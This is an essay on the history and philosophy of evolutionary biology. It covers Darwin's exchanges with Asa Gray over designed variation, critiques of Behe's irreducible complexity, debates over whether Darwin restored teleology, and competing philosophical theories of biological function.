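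Like Gray, the astronomer John Herschel held that an intelligence must continually bias the direction of change. Darwin answered him with the same pigeon example in a letter of 23 May 1861. On 5 June he wrote to Gray that he had come to differ more from him because of the "enormous field of undesigned variability" he had found while studying domestic breeds. This argument is better than the one about wasps because it depends on how organisms vary and requires no assumptions about God's character.

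Gray had asked what would convince Darwin of design. In his letter of 17 September 1861, Darwin called the question "a poser" and suggested an angel whom other people could see too, or a man made of brass or iron and unconnected with any other organism. He had also asked the geologist Charles Lyell, who seemed to agree with Gray, whether God had designed the shape of Darwin's nose. Fanciers had changed their pigeons by selecting similar small differences in the nasal bones, so if Lyell said no, he would have trouble explaining why variations in wild animals were designed.

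### The builder and the stones

Darwin put the argument in its final form at the end of *The Variation of Animals and Plants under Domestication* (1868). He imagines an architect who builds a fine house from uncut stones found at the foot of a precipice, choosing wedge-shaped ones for the arches, long ones for the lintels and flat ones for the roof. The shape of each stone depends on the type of rock, the way it splits, and the storm or earthquake that brought it down. These causes have nothing to do with the house, so the shapes are accidental in relation to the builder's use. Darwin argued that variations are related to selection in the same way. The comparison also answers the complaint that selection explains nothing while the cause of variation is unknown, because we can understand how the house was built without knowing how each stone broke.

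The image presents Gray with a dilemma. If he says that God arranged the variations in domestic animals, then God made the pigeon's tail vary for the fancier's amusement and the dog's jaws vary so that men could breed an animal to pin down bulls for sport. If he says that God did not guide these variations, he has no reason to think that God guided the variations in wild animals, because both sets of variations are of the same kind and follow the same laws.

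Darwin added that if God had ordained every variation, the many harmful ones would seem pointless, and so would the overproduction of young that leads to selection. But he did not claim to have ruled out a creator. He wrote that an omniscient and omnipotent God must foresee and ordain everything, and he found this as hard to reconcile with undesigned variation as predestination is with free will.

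In his review in *The Nation*, Gray pointed out that the comparison was flawed because Darwin's house has an architect who chooses the stones, whereas in nature the house would have to rise without anyone choosing. In a letter to Gray of 8 May 1868, Darwin conceded that he should have contrasted natural selection with selection by breeders. But he held to his main point that whatever is true of preordained variation in a pouter pigeon is also true of it in a wild species. Gray admitted in his reply of 25 May that he had found the "stone-house argument" "unanswerable in substance", so he had merely looked for a vulnerable spot. He now thought that belief in design must rest mostly on faith and on the accumulation of adaptations.

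Gray gave a fuller answer in 1876 in *Evolutionary teleology*, where he compared natural selection to a ship's rudder, which steers but does not propel, and variation to the wind. A willow that saved material by making less pollen might well have an advantage, but he asked why it should begin to make less. He believed that variations arise from within the organism and tend from the start in one or a few directions, so selection alone does not originate adaptations. He also came to see the waste that had troubled him in 1860 as useful, because without a surplus of competitors there would be no selection and no improvement.

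This answer places the design in the system as a whole rather than in particular variations. It avoids the problem of the fantail, but the image of the irrigation channels loses most of its force, because no particular channel now needs a planner. Gray was right that variation is biased, though ordinary mutations are not biased towards what an organism needs. Biologists have also traced much of the cause of variation, which was a mystery to him, to copying errors and damage to DNA. Gray foresaw such a discovery, and wrote in 1860 that it would only take the chain of natural causes one step further back.

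### Why Hodge called Darwinism atheism

In his 1874 book *What Is Darwinism?*, the Princeton theologian Charles Hodge concluded that Darwinism was atheism. He objected to the claim that species arose by accumulating *unintended* variations, which he thought excluded both God's continuing control and any original purpose in creation. He did not base his objection on the idea of descent from earlier species. As Gray acknowledged in his review of the book, also titled *What is Darwinism?*, Hodge allowed that people who believed in evolution might be sincere theists, and he described Darwin himself as one. Hodge even wrote that if God made the organs of plants and animals, the method makes no difference to the question of design.

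Gray replied that Hodge had misread Darwin's word "unintended". He thought Darwin meant only that God had not intended a result separately or intervened to produce it. The *Origin* opens with quotations from William Whewell and Bishop Butler that treat natural laws as the work of God. Each man was partly right about Darwin. The stone-house passage rejects the guidance of particular variations, as Hodge said, but leaves open whether God had a purpose in setting up the laws.

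Hodge also took up Paley's suggestion that a watch able to make watches would show even greater skill in its maker. He thought it absurd that a telescope could make another telescope, because the brass would have to do the work of a mind. Gray answered that animals and plants do build others like themselves out of carbon, oxygen and other elements, and that Hodge did not think this made God unnecessary.

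### Is "unguided" part of the science?

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga revived Gray's side of the dispute in *Where the Conflict Really Lies* (2011). He argues that biologists who call evolution unguided are adding a philosophical claim to their science. When they call mutations random, they mean that mutations do not occur because the organism needs them. Plantinga says God could still cause a particular mutation at the right time without using any mechanism in the organism that detects its needs. The theory could therefore be true even if God guided evolution.

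Elliott Sober reached a similar conclusion about the logic in *Evolution without Naturalism* (2011), although he did not argue that God guides mutations. Evolutionary theory gives probabilities, which do not rule out further causes. A coin may have a one-half chance of landing heads even though the force of the toss and the movement of the air settle each result. Biologists can likewise assign a mutation a small chance without claiming to have listed everything that influenced it. If God were among the unlisted causes, the probabilities could still be correct.

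Whether experiments can detect guidance depends on what the guide is supposed to do. If useful mutations became more common whenever organisms needed them, experiments like Luria and Delbrück's could reveal it, but they have found no such pattern for ordinary mutations. Gray's early claim that species do not produce useless forms could also be tested, and it has failed because most mutations that affect fitness reduce it. A few guided mutations, however, would leave no such pattern. Each human baby has roughly 70 new mutations, so the 130 million or so births in a year bring about nine billion, and no statistical test could pick out one that God caused. Studying mutations also cannot show whether someone chose the laws of nature with living things in mind.

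Sober has argued elsewhere that the bare hypothesis of a designer predicts very little. To predict what a designer would make, we need to know something about the designer's aims and abilities, and our evidence for these must come from outside the case we are trying to explain. Darwin's wasps count against a benevolent and all-powerful designer because we would expect such a designer to allow less suffering. Someone who answers that God may have unknown reasons can maintain the belief despite the wasps, but can then no longer use the eye as evidence for it.

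Plantinga is therefore right about the logic, but his point gives us no reason to believe in guidance. In a debate with him, the philosopher Daniel Dennett accepted that evolutionary theory is compatible with a guiding God, but added that it is equally compatible with the idea that Superman came to Earth over 500 million years ago and set off the rapid spread of animal life in the Cambrian period. Plantinga replies that theists have other grounds for believing in God. If those grounds are good, the case for guidance depends on them.

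### Irreducible complexity

The biochemist Michael Behe made a claim that evidence can test more directly. In *Darwin's Black Box* (1996), he accepted that species share ancestors but argued that selection could not have built certain structures inside cells. He called a system irreducibly complex if several well-matched parts contribute to its basic function and removing any one of them effectively stops it working. A mousetrap, for example, catches no mice if its base, spring, hammer, catch or holding bar is missing. Behe's best-known biological example is the bacterial flagellum, a rotating tail that drives some bacteria through liquid. He argued that if a partly built flagellum cannot propel a bacterium, selection for swimming cannot favour the steps towards a complete one. He granted that such a system might arise by an indirect route, but thought this much less likely as the number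 of parts grew.

His argument relies on the effect of removing a part today as evidence of how the system arose. The geneticist Hermann Muller had explained in 1918 why this can mislead. A new part may at first be merely helpful, then become essential because later changes depend on it. Some early fish could get oxygen through lungs as well as gills. Most land vertebrates have no gills, so losing their lungs is fatal.

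The parts may also have had other uses before. Some bacteria inject proteins into other cells through a needle-like structure, much of whose base is made of proteins related to those at the base of the flagellum. A set of parts like this can therefore be useful without a rotating tail. Gene comparisons suggest that the needle evolved from the flagellum, so it is probably not a surviving ancestor. Biologists have partly reconstructed how the flagellum arose, but they don't know every step.

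Gregory Finnigan, Joseph Thornton and colleagues worked out such a history for a smaller system in *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine* (2012). Yeast cells have a pump that moves acid across membranes. It contains a ring made from three kinds of protein, and it fails if any of the three is missing. In animals and most other relatives of yeast, the ring needs only two. The researchers inferred the sequences of the ancestral proteins, made them, and put them into living yeast, where the ancestral two-protein ring worked. One of the ring's genes was later duplicated, and the protein from each copy lost the ability to fit in some positions, so the cell came to need both. A single mutation in each copy was enough to reproduce the main losses.

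The yeast ring meets Behe's definition of irreducible complexity, yet it arose from ordinary mutations and worked at every stage. Irreducible complexity is therefore not a reliable sign of design. But the experiment does not explain how a new function arises, because the ring with three kinds of protein does the same job as the older one.

In *The Edge of Evolution* (2007), Behe turned to mutations and proposed that many important ones were not random, which brought him close to Gray's view. He started from an estimate that resistance to the drug chloroquine arises about once in 10²⁰ malaria parasites. He reasoned that a feature requiring two changes that unlikely would arise once in 10⁴⁰ organisms, which he considered more than have ever lived. Multiplying the odds this way is correct only if both changes must occur together. If the first is useful by itself, it can spread, and the second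 can then occur in any of a vast number of organisms that carry the first.

In 2014, Robert Summers and colleagues tested more than a hundred versions of the parasite's resistance protein. They found that it needed at least two mutations to carry any chloroquine, much as Behe had supposed. Further mutations, added in the right order, raised its activity in steps, and some versions reached full activity with only four mutations in total.

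## Did Darwin abolish teleology or give it a new basis?

Gray and Darwin never agreed about whether God had guided variation, but in 1874 they agreed that Darwin had brought teleology back into biology. Writing in *Nature*, Gray called this a great service to science. Darwin wrote to Gray on 5 June 1874 that the remark especially pleased him and that he did not think anyone else had noticed the point. He had evidently forgotten that Gray had already made it in 1862.

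Friedrich Engels had drawn the opposite conclusion. He read the *Origin* within weeks of its publication and wrote to Karl Marx that it had demolished the last part of teleology still standing. In an 1861 letter to the socialist Ferdinand Lassalle, Marx wrote that Darwin had dealt teleology in natural science a mortal blow but had also explained its rational meaning.

### Praise and blame

The philosopher John Beatty sorted Darwin's early readers by whether they thought he had promoted or undermined teleology, and by whether they approved. Lennox (1993), in *Darwin was a Teleologist*, reproduces the result:

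| | For promoting teleology | For undermining teleology |
|---|---|---|
| Praised Darwin | Asa Gray | Thomas Huxley, Hermann von Helmholtz, Emil du Bois-Reymond |
| Blamed Darwin | Albert von Kölliker | Karl Ernst von Baer |

Kölliker, a Swiss anatomist who opposed teleology, could find plenty of it in the *Origin*, where Darwin writes that selection works for the good of each being and that organs serve purposes. Von Baer, an embryologist, believed that living nature develops towards goals and objected that Darwin had left these goals out.

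In his 1864 reply to Kölliker, Huxley wrote that he thought Darwin had given teleology, as commonly understood, its deathblow. He compared organisms on the teleological view to rifle bullets fired at a target, and organisms on Darwin's view to grapeshot, of which one piece hits something and the rest miss. He added that, according to Darwinism, cats exist because they catch mice well, not in order to catch mice well. Huxley meant this as a rejection of teleology, but it still explains the existence of cats by something that cats do.

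Five years later Huxley wrote that evolution left untouched a "wider teleology", which rested on evolution's fundamental proposition. Lennox suggests that this would describe Darwin's practice correctly if Huxley meant natural selection. But the proposition Huxley gave was that the whole world results from the interaction, under definite laws, of the molecules in an original cosmic cloud. A believer in purpose can always claim that someone arranged those molecules to produce the present world, and Huxley thought nobody could disprove this. His wider teleology is therefore close to the "designed laws" that Darwin considered in 1860, and it does not help anyone find out what a flower or an eye is for.

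The two German physiologists in the table had rejected final causes before they read Darwin. In *Femmes finales*, Haig (2023) recounts du Bois-Reymond's 1842 report that he and a colleague, Ernst Brücke, had sworn an oath that only ordinary physical and chemical forces act within organisms. Haig thinks this change in physiology did more than the *Origin* to drive final causes out of biologists' vocabulary. The dates support him for physiology. He adds that physiologists continued to reason about what organs were for, but treated the habit as a guilty secret.

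Gray praised Darwin for giving biology "Morphology wedded to Teleology" in place of an older contest between them. In a debate in Paris in 1830, Georges Cuvier had argued that an animal's way of life determines how its parts are arranged, while Étienne Geoffroy Saint-Hilaire held that animals share a common plan whatever their parts are used for. A bat's wing and a mole's paw, for example, contain corresponding bones. Darwin explained the common plan by common descent and the fit to a way of life by natural selection. He gave selection priority because the shared plan contains the adaptations of earlier ancestors. Lennox points out that Darwin's contemporaries took this as siding with teleology.

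### Why primroses have two kinds of flower

Lennox bases much of his case on a paper that Darwin read to the Linnean Society after publishing the *Origin*. The paper is about primroses and cowslips, two species of *Primula*. Each plant bears one of two forms of flower, and the forms are about equally common. In the long-styled form, the stigma, which receives pollen, stands at the mouth of the flower, and the anthers, which release pollen, sit halfway down the tube. In the short-styled form, these positions are reversed. An insect that visits one form picks up pollen on the part of its body that will touch the stigma of the other form.

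Darwin pollinated flowers by hand, both within each form and between the two, and compared the seed they produced. Both kinds of pollination could produce seed, but each form's pollen was less potent on stigmas of its own form. The plants therefore needed pollen from the other form to be fully fertile, although every flower had both male and female organs. Darwin wrote that this arrangement favours crossing between distinct individuals, and that nobody would understand the "final cause" of many flowers' structure without considering this.

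Lennox sets out the reasoning in five steps:

1. Cowslips have two forms of flower.
2. Having two forms makes crosses between the forms more common and fertilisation within a form less common.
3. Crosses between the forms are more fertile and produce more vigorous offspring.
4. Natural selection would therefore favour having two forms.
5. Cowslips have two forms because this promotes crossing.

The experiments supported the second step and the part of the third about fertility. Darwin could also draw on what breeders and naturalists knew about the vigour of offspring from crosses. The fifth step does not strictly follow from the fourth, because a trait that selection would favour may have become established in some other way. Darwin offered a plausible history. If some early plants had styles and stamens whose lengths slightly encouraged crossing, they would have left more and stronger offspring,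 and selection could have increased the difference.

Many plants avoid self-fertilisation by having separate sexes or by ripening their male and female organs at different times. Darwin admitted that he did not know why *Primula* had acquired this unusual method instead, and he did not claim to know the final cause of sex itself.

### How an effect can explain its cause

The fifth step seems to put the effect before the cause, which Mayr gave as one reason for biologists' unease about teleology. The difficulty disappears once we distinguish a trait from its separate instances. A cowslip's flowers owe their shape to crossing in earlier springs, not to the crossing they bring about this spring. Similar flowers brought about that earlier crossing, the plants that bore them left more descendants as a result, and the descendants inherited the shape. Earlier instances of the effect therefore explain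 later instances of the trait, and every cause comes before its effect.

An engineer can also explain why a machine has a certain part by what the part does, but the engineer has that effect in mind beforehand and so can fit a part that has never yet done its job. Selection, by contrast, depends on effects that have already occurred. The fact that long styles promote crossing therefore does not explain why the first cowslip ancestor with a slightly longer style had one, since no plant had yet gained anything from it.

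As with feathers, an organ may first have spread because of a use other than its present one. In his book on orchids, Darwin compared living things to a machine built for a new purpose from old wheels, springs and pulleys. He thought that almost every part of every organism had probably served other purposes in its ancestors. He was still willing to call a part specially adapted for its present purpose, because selection would favour the slight changes that fitted it for that purpose.

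The bog orchid, which Darwin knew as *Malaxis paludosa*, shows that selection can take a roundabout route that an all-powerful creator would not have needed. In most orchids the ovary twists as the flower develops, which brings the enlarged lower petal, or labellum, round to the bottom. In the bog orchid the labellum is at the top again because the ovary twists twice as far, turning the flower through a full circle, rather than losing its twist. Darwin reasoned that if plants with less twisted ovaries did not happen to occur, selection could reach the same position through plants with more twisted ones.

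### Real teleology or a manner of speaking?

The biologist Michael Ghiselin called Darwin's orchid book a "metaphysical satire" on natural theology in *The triumph of the Darwinian method* (1991), first published in 1969. He argued that evolution, having no foresight, should produce clumsy contraptions that nobody would have planned. In a foreword to a 1984 reprint of the orchid book, he called it a myth that Darwin had brought teleology back, and wrote that Darwin had done the opposite in any nontrivial sense of the word.

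Lennox replies that there is no positive evidence of satire. He thinks Ghiselin needs the hypothesis only because Ghiselin assumes that Darwin could not have used "final cause" seriously. Darwin also used the term in private notes, where he had no reason for satire. In one note he asked himself whether it was an "anomaly" for him to talk of final causes, and reminded himself of "barren Virgins". This was an allusion to Francis Bacon, who had compared the search for final causes to a virgin consecrated to God, who gives birth to nothing. Darwin considered this objection and still used the term in the *Origin* and afterwards.

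Ghiselin and Lennox argued the point again in *Biology and Philosophy*. In *Darwin's language may seem teleological, but his thinking is another matter* (1994), Ghiselin maintained that Darwin used teleological metaphors in a "teleonomic" context. "Teleonomy" is a modern word for goal-directed organisation that avoids the implications of "teleology". Ghiselin also warned that people who have given up special creation and vital forces can still fall into harmful teleological reasoning. Lennox replied in *Teleology by another name* (1994) and restated his position in *Myth 16* (2024), a chapter of *Darwin Mythology*, where he argues that Darwin valued teleological thinking in biology but denied that it was evidence of divine design.

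Neither of them believes that a designer, an inner force or any foresight produced the cowslip's flowers. They disagree about whether an explanation that mentions only past effects counts as teleology. Someone on Ghiselin's side can point out that the cowslip's history consists of particular pollinations, births and deaths, each with ordinary physical causes, and that no end appears in the list. But the list alone would not explain why one arrangement of the flower spread and others did not. The advantage *s* in the formula for a spreading variant is only a number, and to explain why it is greater than zero we have to say what the variant does.

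This is a good reply, but it does not give Lennox everything he wants. Hard pebbles on a beach outlast soft ones, so most of the pebbles are hard because hardness resists wear. Nobody thinks they are hard *in order to* resist wear. Lennox can exclude pebbles because his third step requires the effect to be an advantage to the organism, and nothing is good or bad for a pebble. His case therefore depends on the notion of advantage as well as on selection. If advantage means only survival and reproduction, a critic can say talk of ends adds nothing to the causal explanation.

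Darwin gave some support to both sides when the botanist Alphonse de Candolle criticised his use of "object", "end" and "purpose". In a letter to de Candolle of 3 August 1877, he admitted that there was much justice in the criticism and that he might always have written "beneficial or serviceable effect" instead. But he also argued that anyone who believes natural selection gradually modified an organ for a special purpose may use the words correctly "though no conscious being has intervened". In a letter of 24 January 1881, he joked that he had vowed never to write "purpose" again but could not easily cure himself of "a vicious habit". He added that the word is difficult to avoid when trying to work out the use of a structure.

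These letters support Lennox's view of what Darwin thought, because Darwin would have had no reason to defend the words as correct if he had regarded them as mere metaphor. They also show that he was willing to do without them.

*Did Darwin Banish Teleology from Nature or Not?* (2024), a critical review of Lennox's chapter, objects that the purposes of organs are trivial compared with the purpose Darwin denied, that of the evolutionary process as a whole. It cites an 1881 letter in which Darwin told the philosopher William Graham that he could not see why the existence of natural laws should imply purpose. The distinction is fair, and it explains how some of the readers in Beatty's table could disagree without either side misreading Darwin. But the purposes of organs were not trivial in this dispute, because Paley had based his argument on what eyes are for.

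Lennox's own explanation of the confused reception is that nineteenth-century readers knew of two sources of ends in nature, a divine plan and a vital force within the organism, and Darwin used neither in his explanations. Gray read a divine plan into them anyway. Readers who saw that the plan was missing tended to conclude that the ends must be missing too.

### Filter or creative cause?

Early in the twentieth century, the botanist Hugo de Vries ended a book with a colleague's quip that natural selection may explain the survival of the fittest but not their arrival. On this view, which is close to Gray's, selection only filters variants, and whatever produced them is the real source of an adaptation.

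Elliott Sober developed a precise version of this idea in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). He imagined a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The entrance test explains why all the children in the room can read, but not why any one of them can, because that child would have been able to read even without the test. Similarly, Sober argued, selection explains why a population consists mostly of individuals with a certain trait, while inheritance and development explain why each individual has it.

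Karen Neander replied that the classroom analogy leaves out cumulative selection. Her point, which also undermines Behe's argument from multiplied odds, is that spreading a useful first mutation gives the second many more chances to occur alongside it. If each mutation occurs once in a million births and selection spreads the first from one individual in a million to everyone, the combination becomes a million times more likely to arise, although selection causes neither mutation. A school whose entrance test affected which children were born would be a better comparison.

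Neander's argument shows that selection helps to explain how complex adaptations arise as well as why they survive. Whether it also refutes Sober depends on what he denied. *What selection can and cannot explain* (Helgeson 2013) interprets Sober as claiming that selection cannot explain why an organism has its traits rather than *the very same organism* having different ones. If selection had gone differently, this cowslip's parents might never have existed. On the view that an individual could not have had different parents, the result would have been another cowslip, not this one with different flowers.

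Birch (2012), in *The negative view of natural selection*, finds it surprising that the reach of a biological explanation should depend on such a question about identity. He argues that Sober's reasoning, which Denis Walsh and Joel Pust later strengthened, relies on a faulty test of explanatory relevance. But he also rejects a tempting argument for the opposite conclusion, which is that selection helps to explain why my ancestors reproduced, so it helps to explain why I exist, and therefore why I have an opposable thumb. Birch points out that by the same reasoning I could explain my thumb by saying that my ancestors benefited from having an appendix.

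In *Organismic Traits and the Explanatory Scope of Natural Selection*, Cheng thinks the two sides are partly answering different questions. One side wants to explain the whole fact that an organism has a trait, while the other wants to explain only why it has that trait rather than a different one. He considers both requests legitimate but still thinks Sober's claim is false as a universal rule. One of his counterexamples is symbiosis. If an insect survives a poison only because bacteria in its gut break the poison down, selection among those bacteria during the insect's life could explain why that particular insect is resistant.

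Darwin's account of *Primula* does not depend on whether Sober or Neander is right. He set out to explain why a species has two forms of flower in about equal numbers, which is a fact about the species, since a single cowslip has only one form. Sober can therefore accept that cowslips have two forms because this promotes crossing. His view matters more for a comparison with Aristotle, who found ends in the growth of a single seedling. If Sober is right, selection gives ends a new basis only in populations, and the seedling has its form because of its parents and its development. If Neander is right, what flowers did for earlier cowslips also helps to explain the flowers of an individual cowslip today.

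## What does it mean to say that an organ is for something?

Darwin worked out what a cowslip's flowers are for without defining "for". Philosophers began trying to define it in the mid-twentieth century, and they have usually wanted a theory of function to meet three requirements. It should help explain why a trait is there. It should distinguish functions from accidental benefits, such as a nose's ability to hold up spectacles. It should also allow for malfunction, so that a heart too damaged to pump still has the function of pumping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that not everyone accepts all three requirements, and much of the dispute is about which to give up.

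Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel tried early on to meet the first demand by deduction. Blood circulates in this animal, circulation requires a heart, so the animal has a heart. The second premise is false, because an artificial pump can also circulate blood. If we say only that a heart would be *enough* for circulation, the premise is true but the conclusion no longer follows. Cummins (1975) pointed out in *Functional Analysis* that his left kidney had the function of removing waste from his blood, but he did not need it for that as long as the right one worked.

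### From Wright's formula to selected effects

The philosopher Larry Wright proposed a much simpler account in 1973. Godfrey-Smith recalls that definitions of function had by then grown to "at least six lines long". Wright's has two clauses. The function of X is Z if:

1. X is there because it does Z, and
2. Z results from X's being there.

The formula covers artefacts as well as organs. Wipers are on a car because they clear the windscreen, and hearts are in animals because they pump blood. The second clause requires the effect to result from the thing's being there, which excludes cases such as oxygen in the blood. Oxygen is there because it binds to haemoglobin, but the binding is how it got there, so the binding doesn't result from its being there.

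Christopher Boorse gave a counterexample to Wright's formula in 1976. A scientist notices a break in the rubber hose that connects his laser to a supply of chlorine, but the escaping gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The break is still there because it releases gas, and the release of gas results from the break. By Wright's formula, the function of the break is to release gas, which is implausible.

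Wright's "because" covers anything that keeps a thing in place. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander narrowed it to a history of selection, which excludes the broken hose because no selection among hoses produced the break. Buller gives a standard version of their theory, in which a trait has the function of producing an effect if selection once favoured the trait over alternatives because it had produced that effect. Neander's definition refers to inclusive fitness, so a worker bee's sting can have a function even though she leaves no offspring. Millikan's applies to anything that is a copy of earlier things and exists partly because of what they did.

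This theory explains malfunction well. A heart's function depends on what hearts did in its owner's ancestors, so a heart that cannot pump can still have the function of pumping. Garson, in *Functions and Populations*, compares having a function to being a sibling, which also depends on history.

A trait can outlive the use for which it first spread, as feathers may have done. Godfrey-Smith therefore proposed in 1994 that only selection in the recent past should determine a trait's function. On his account, a cave fish's remnant eye no longer has the function of seeing if selection stopped favouring sight long ago.

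Garson extends the theory to selection within a lifetime. Neurons do not have offspring, but some last longer than others because of what they do. An infant may learn that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a soft one, and keep using it for that reason. Garson defines a function as an activity that caused a trait to reproduce more, or to last longer, than others in a population, so new functions can arise during an animal's life.

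The extension risks giving functions to the hard pebbles that outlast soft ones on a beach. Garson added the words "in a population" to exclude such cases, reasoning that neurons, unlike pebbles, affect one another's chances of lasting. He has since said that his formulation of the theory caused new problems. Members of rival species also affect one another's chances, so *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition* objects that whole organisms could acquire functions by outcompeting another species. Bourrat (2021) likewise argues that the extended theory gives functions to things that do not seem to have any. The older version avoids these results by requiring reproduction, but it then cannot explain how a newly learned habit comes to have a function.

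### What a part does now

Cummins gave up the demand that a thing's function explain why it is there. He imagined a stone fragment that falls from a ruined building and lodges in a mosaic, where local people use its shadow to tell the time for centuries. Even if telling the time is now the stone's function, that does not explain why it is there. Cummins thought the same was true of organs. Whether an organism has a certain organ depends on the genetic plan it inherits, and he argued that an organism's success or failure does not alter its plan.

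He supported this with the example of the contractile vacuole, which pumps excess water out of single-celled organisms in fresh water and keeps them from bursting. Some marine species also have one, although they tend to lose water rather than take in too much. Cummins concluded that the vacuole must be there for some reason other than what it does. A selected-effect theorist can answer that the marine species may have inherited it from freshwater ancestors that needed it. Cummins's general argument resembles Sober's later classroom argument, and Neander's reply applies to both, because the success of earlier plans affects which new ones are likely to arise.

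For Cummins, functions explain what a larger system can do. A car factory can produce cars because each worker or machine on the line can do a simpler task, and that task is its function. His formula, slightly simplified, is:

*x has the function of doing F in a system s, relative to an explanation of how s can do G, if x can do F in s and the explanation correctly accounts for G partly by citing x's ability to do F.*

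The heart has the function of pumping relative to an explanation of how blood carries oxygen and food around the body. Biologists can identify this causal role without knowing whether pumping helps the animal survive. Cummins argued that if flying became a waste of energy for pigeons, their wings would still have the function of enabling them to fly.

The formula allows many effects to count as functions. The heart's beat helps to explain the throbbing noise that the circulatory system makes, so the formula would give the heart a function in making that noise. Cummins replied that such an explanation is hardly worth giving, because the parts do much the same sort of thing as the whole. Talk of functions is more useful when simple parts, organised in a complicated way, produce an ability quite unlike their own. He admitted that this is a matter of degree. The formula also does not require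 the result to be good for anyone, so a blood vessel can have the function of feeding a tumour.

Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno offered a different present-day account in 2009, the organisational theory. On their view, a trait has a function if it helps maintain a system's organisation, that organisation produces and maintains the trait, and the system has parts that contribute in different ways. The heart keeps blood moving, and the blood brings the oxygen that keeps the heart's cells alive. The theory is close to Kant's idea that each part of an organism is both cause and effect of the others. A candle flame also keeps itself going, by melting and drawing up more wax, but the last condition excludes it because it has no distinct parts with different jobs.

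Each theory gives a different set of answers about the usual test cases:

| Case | Wright | Selected effect | Causal role | Organisational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The heart's pumping | Function | Function | Function, in explaining circulation | Function |
| The heart's sound | Not a function | Not a function | Function only in explaining something like the body's noise | Not a function |
| The nose's support for spectacles | Not a function | Not a function | Function, in explaining how the wearer sees | Unclear if the wearer needs spectacles to survive |
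| A heart too deformed to pump | No function, read literally | Still has the function of pumping | No function of pumping | No function of pumping, though a weak heart may perform it badly |
| A useful trait on its first appearance | No function yet | No function yet | Function | Function once it helps to maintain the body |

The selected-effect theory gives the expected answer in every row except perhaps the last. If a mutation gives an animal better eyesight, it seems odd to wait for its descendants before saying the change is for seeing. The Brains Blog's *Selection is Inescapable* replies that new traits usually modify old ones and inherit their functions. When a flat patch of light-sensitive cells first folded inwards, it already had the function of detecting light, and sensing the light's direction was initially only a beneficial side effect.

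This reply reduces the oddity but does not remove it. Some philosophers therefore define a trait's function by what the trait tends to contribute to survival and reproduction, whatever its past. In the version presented in The Brains Blog's *Rethinking Functions* (2024), selection can favour an effect because it is already a function, whereas the selected-effect theory puts selection first. This gives the new trait a function at once, but the theory still needs selection to explain why the trait is common.

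Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez criticised the organisational theory in 2016 for how it handles traits that benefit offspring. Sperm and parental care do little to maintain the animal that provides them, so the theory can count them as functional only by treating parents and offspring as parts of one continuing organisation. But then a parent's care has its function because earlier care helped to produce the animals that now provide it. Artiga and Martínez concluded that the theory has the same structure as Wright's. They seem to be right about such traits, but the theory still differs from the selected-effect theory in not requiring any variants that lost out, so a trait could have a function even if every ancestor had it.

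### Harvey and Swampman

William Harvey wrote in 1616 that the heart's function was to pump blood through the arteries. He had never heard of natural selection, so he cannot have meant that selection had favoured hearts for pumping. Millikan answers that her theory is about what functions are, not what people have in mind. People could likewise recognise water before chemists discovered that it is H₂O. Neander says she is analysing the concept modern biologists use, which may not have been Harvey's.

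Either reply meets the objection, but Harvey's case is still relevant to how we identify functions. He studied the heart's causal role, meaning what it does in a living body. Ron Amundson and George Lauder argued in 1994 that palaeontologists must also study causal roles, because they usually cannot find out what selection acted on in extinct animals. Causal roles may therefore be our best guide to functions, even if an effect is a function only because of its history of selection.

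A second objection to the selected-effect theory comes from a story that Donald Davidson told in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys Davidson's body nearby, and by coincidence turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. Davidson asked whether this Swampman would have thoughts, but we can also ask whether Swampman's heart has a function. It pumps as Davidson's did but has no history of selection. On the selected-effect theory, it therefore has no function and would not be malfunctioning if it stopped. On the causal-role and organisational theories, it has from the start the function of pumping.

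Millikan's comparison with water also applies to Swampman's heart. A liquid that looks and tastes like water is not water if it has a different chemical make-up, and Swampman's heart may likewise only resemble a heart that has a function. All real hearts have a history, so the theory need not give a natural-sounding answer about a heart without one. But a doctor who treated Swampman for a heart attack would not care where he came from. The doctor's idea of a failing heart seems to depend at least partly on what the rest of the body needs from it now.

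Many philosophers respond by accepting two notions of function. Garson applies the selected-effect theory only to the sense that allows malfunction, and recognises a weaker sense that covers whatever a structure enables an organism to do. Godfrey-Smith also opposes merging the notion that explains why a part is there with the one that explains what it contributes. Confusing the two can cause scientific disputes. In 2012 the ENCODE project, a large survey of the human genome, assigned biochemical functions to 80% of it. Critics such as the biochemist Ford Doolittle replied that a stretch of DNA can take part in chemical reactions even if selection never favoured it for doing so.

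### Selection in a changing environment

Supporters of the selected-effect theory claim that only selected-effect functions explain why traits exist. Christie, Brusse and colleagues (2022), in *Are biological traits explained by their ‘selected effect’ functions?*, argue that these functions explain traits only when selection is unusually simple. Suppose that biting flies avoid stripes and that this preference never changes. Striped zebras get fewer bites and leave more offspring, until every zebra has stripes. Deterring flies is then the selected effect of the stripes and explains why zebras have them.

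If the flies evolve too, and those that specialise in the most common pattern do best, then stripes protect a zebra only while most of the animals around it are plain. If striped animals became the majority, the flies would come to prefer them. In this case stripes spread because they were rare, but under the theory their function is the same as before and does not include their rarity. Christie and colleagues do not claim that zebras evolved this way.

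They also discuss the Gouldian finch of northern Australia. Red-headed birds are aggressive and drive black-headed birds from nesting holes, while black-headed birds put more effort into raising young. There is about one red-headed bird for every three black-headed ones. Biologists model such cases with the Hawk–Dove game, in which two animals contest a resource worth V. A Hawk takes it from a Dove, and two Doves share it. Two Hawks fight, and the loser pays a cost C that is greater than V. If Hawks make up a fraction p of the population, the average scores are:

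Hawk: p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V

Dove: (1 − p)V/2

Hawks and Doves have equal average payoffs when the proportion of Hawks, p, is V/C. In this simple model, if payoffs are equal at one Hawk in four, the harm from losing a fight is four times the value of the resource. With V = 2 and C = 8, for example, both types average 0.75 when a quarter of the population are Hawks. Hawks increase if they fall to a tenth of the population, where they average 1.5 and Doves 0.9, and decrease if they rise to half, where they average −0.5 and Doves 0.5.

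The selected effect of the red-headed finches' aggression is beating rivals to nesting holes. This effect alone does not explain why only a quarter of the finches are aggressive. Christie and colleagues add that it cannot fully explain why any are aggressive, because models suggest that a red-headed population would collapse without black-headed birds.

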